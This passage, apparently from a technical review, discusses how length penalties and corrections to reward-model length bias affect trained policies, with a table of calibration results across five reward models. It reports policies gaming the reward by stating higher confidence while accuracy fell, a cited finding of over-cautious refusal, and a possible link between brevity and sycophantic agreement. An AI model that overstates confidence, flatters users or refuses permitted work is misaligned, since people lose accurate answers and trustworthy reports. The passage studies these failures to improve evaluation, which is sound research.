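The strongest length penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 on TriviaQA and was essentially unchanged on MMLU. Confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right. Training without a penalty had left confidence and accuracy about where they started, so the penalty caused the change.

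Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. Other studies have found that reward models score confident answers higher than hedged ones, and hedging makes answers longer. A policy trained to be brief could therefore drop its hedges first.

The loss of accuracy is clearer than the shift to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, about 15 of them from the fall in accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model favoured confidence in these policies' responses. Perhaps the penalty mainly damaged the policy's ability to answer open questions without lowering its stated confidence to match, which would be closer to overcorrection. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

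The penalty at λ = 8 was also stronger than necessary. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, but λ = 8 left them 22 tokens shorter than at the start. At λ = 4, the average length was close to the starting policy's, and the signs of overconfidence were at or near the limit of what four runs could detect.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about length balancing, because it penalised length in the reward without changing the reward model's training pairs. In the ideal case worked out earlier, balancing also adds a length penalty to an otherwise unchanged score, so the same risk exists in principle, although the data determines the size of that penalty. Retraining a real reward model on balanced pairs may also change the weights it gives to confidence or detail, whereas subtracting a length penalty leaves those weights unchanged.

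A 2025 study by Miao and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, suggests a different side effect, over-cautious refusal. This was the fault that remained when policies trained with a similar length penalty still got worse late in training. Miao and colleagues gave examples but didn't compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

### Two published corrections under best-of-N selection

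Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. To compare two responses, they subtract the part of the gap that length predicts:

corrected gap = [s(A) − s(B)] − [trend(length of A) − trend(length of B)]

The trend is the score that the reward model typically gives to responses of a certain length, whatever the prompt. The method estimates it at each length by fitting a straight line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length and reducing the influence of outliers. The calculation takes 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on one processor.

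The method assumes that true quality is, on average, the same at every length. If longer answers are better, it also removes the reward for that difference. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. They also tested four combinations of policy and reward model, and in all four, policies trained on the corrected scores won more comparisons after adjustment for length.

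On general prompts, this calibration cut the average size of the pooled length correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037, but changed the sign of the within-prompt correlation for three of them. Lamparth and colleagues also tested it on grade-school maths questions and checked the quality of the answers that each model selected from 64 candidates. The table shows the within-prompt correlation before and after calibration, the length-adjusted win rate of the answers selected after calibration against those selected before, and the accuracy of the selected maths solutions.

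| Reward model | General prompts, correlation | General prompts, win rate | Maths, correlation | Maths, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
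| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |

On general prompts, the three changes of sign were all in Skywork models, while the AllenAI model's existing preference for shorter answers grew. On maths questions, all four newer models favoured longer solutions more than before.

The opposite signs probably arise because the trend mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Hard maths questions tend to get long solutions with low scores, so the trend falls with length, and subtracting it gives longer solutions to every question a bonus. On general prompts the trend usually rises with length, so subtracting it penalises longer answers.

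Calibration mostly had a small effect on the selected answers. Win rates stayed within two points of 50%, and only the AllenAI model lost much accuracy in maths. The second correction, which removes a verbosity direction from the model's internal representation, brought all five correlations on general prompts closer to zero. With four of the reward models, its selections won between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons, but with the AllenAI model they won only 46.2%, a larger loss than any calibration caused. Lamparth and Fein helped develop this second correction.

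Length was the only feature the researchers measured, so this test doesn't show substitution. They could also have detected the failure without optimising against the reward model, because the correlation within prompts on the starting policy's samples would have shown the changes of sign.

### What the published results on length balancing can show

Lamparth and colleagues consider the published results on length balancing consistent with overcorrection, but they can't rule out harmful substitution. On RLCD, simulated annotators preferred the ordinary policy to the one trained with the balanced reward model. Because balancing had barely reduced the length correlation, Lamparth and colleagues argue that an overly strong length correction is an unlikely cause. The remaining explanations in their scheme are that balancing removed useful information or that the policy moved towards another feature.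 On Stack, the balanced policy won, which fits either success or contaminated success. Bu and colleagues' balanced policy performed poorly, which fits both overcorrection and substitution.

Nobody measured whether these policies had become more confident, more agreeable or more heavily formatted, so the results don't distinguish between the explanations. The scheme also omits a simpler possible cause, which is that balancing shrinks the training set. Any loss of quality from having less data would be classified as overcorrection or substitution, even if the change in how the model treats length didn't contribute to it.

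The same gap appears in the wider literature. Of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, five reduced quality in at least one setting. Another twelve produced better policies, but their developers didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. These twelve include the random-pair training of Liu and colleagues, the rewritten pairs of Kim and colleagues and the length-limited prompts of Cai and colleagues. For the remaining thirteen, the published evidence doesn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. Studies of length balancing lack measurements like that of Shinoda and colleagues, who found more exclamation marks after a length penalty.

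### The evaluation they recommend

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by examining the responses a policy produces when trained or selected with it. The developer runs best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning twice, with and without the correction, and compares the two sets of responses. The comparison should cover true quality, along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Whoever judges quality should not use the same criteria as the reward model, because such a judge would share its faults.

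Sycophancy may be tied to length. In 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. Pressure to be brief might therefore encourage agreement. The finding is only an association, however, and in the reinforcement learning experiment the length penalty had no significant effect on how often policies abandoned an answer when a user challenged it.

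They also recommend several checks on the correction itself:

- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, since the outcome can depend on the starting policy.
- Report length correlations within prompts as well as pooled ones, and the spread of the scores before and after the correction.
- Estimate the correction on more than one set of responses, for example one judged by people and one judged by language models.
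- If quality doesn't improve, apply the correction at partial strength. If some weaker version beats the uncorrected reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful.

Length balancing could be applied at partial strength by removing only some of the surplus pairs in which the longer response won. Each strength would require training a new reward model and a new policy, so this check would take much more compute than changing a penalty in the reward.

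Even the full evaluation can rule out substitution only among the features the developer measures. It also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on some questions and too cautious on others.
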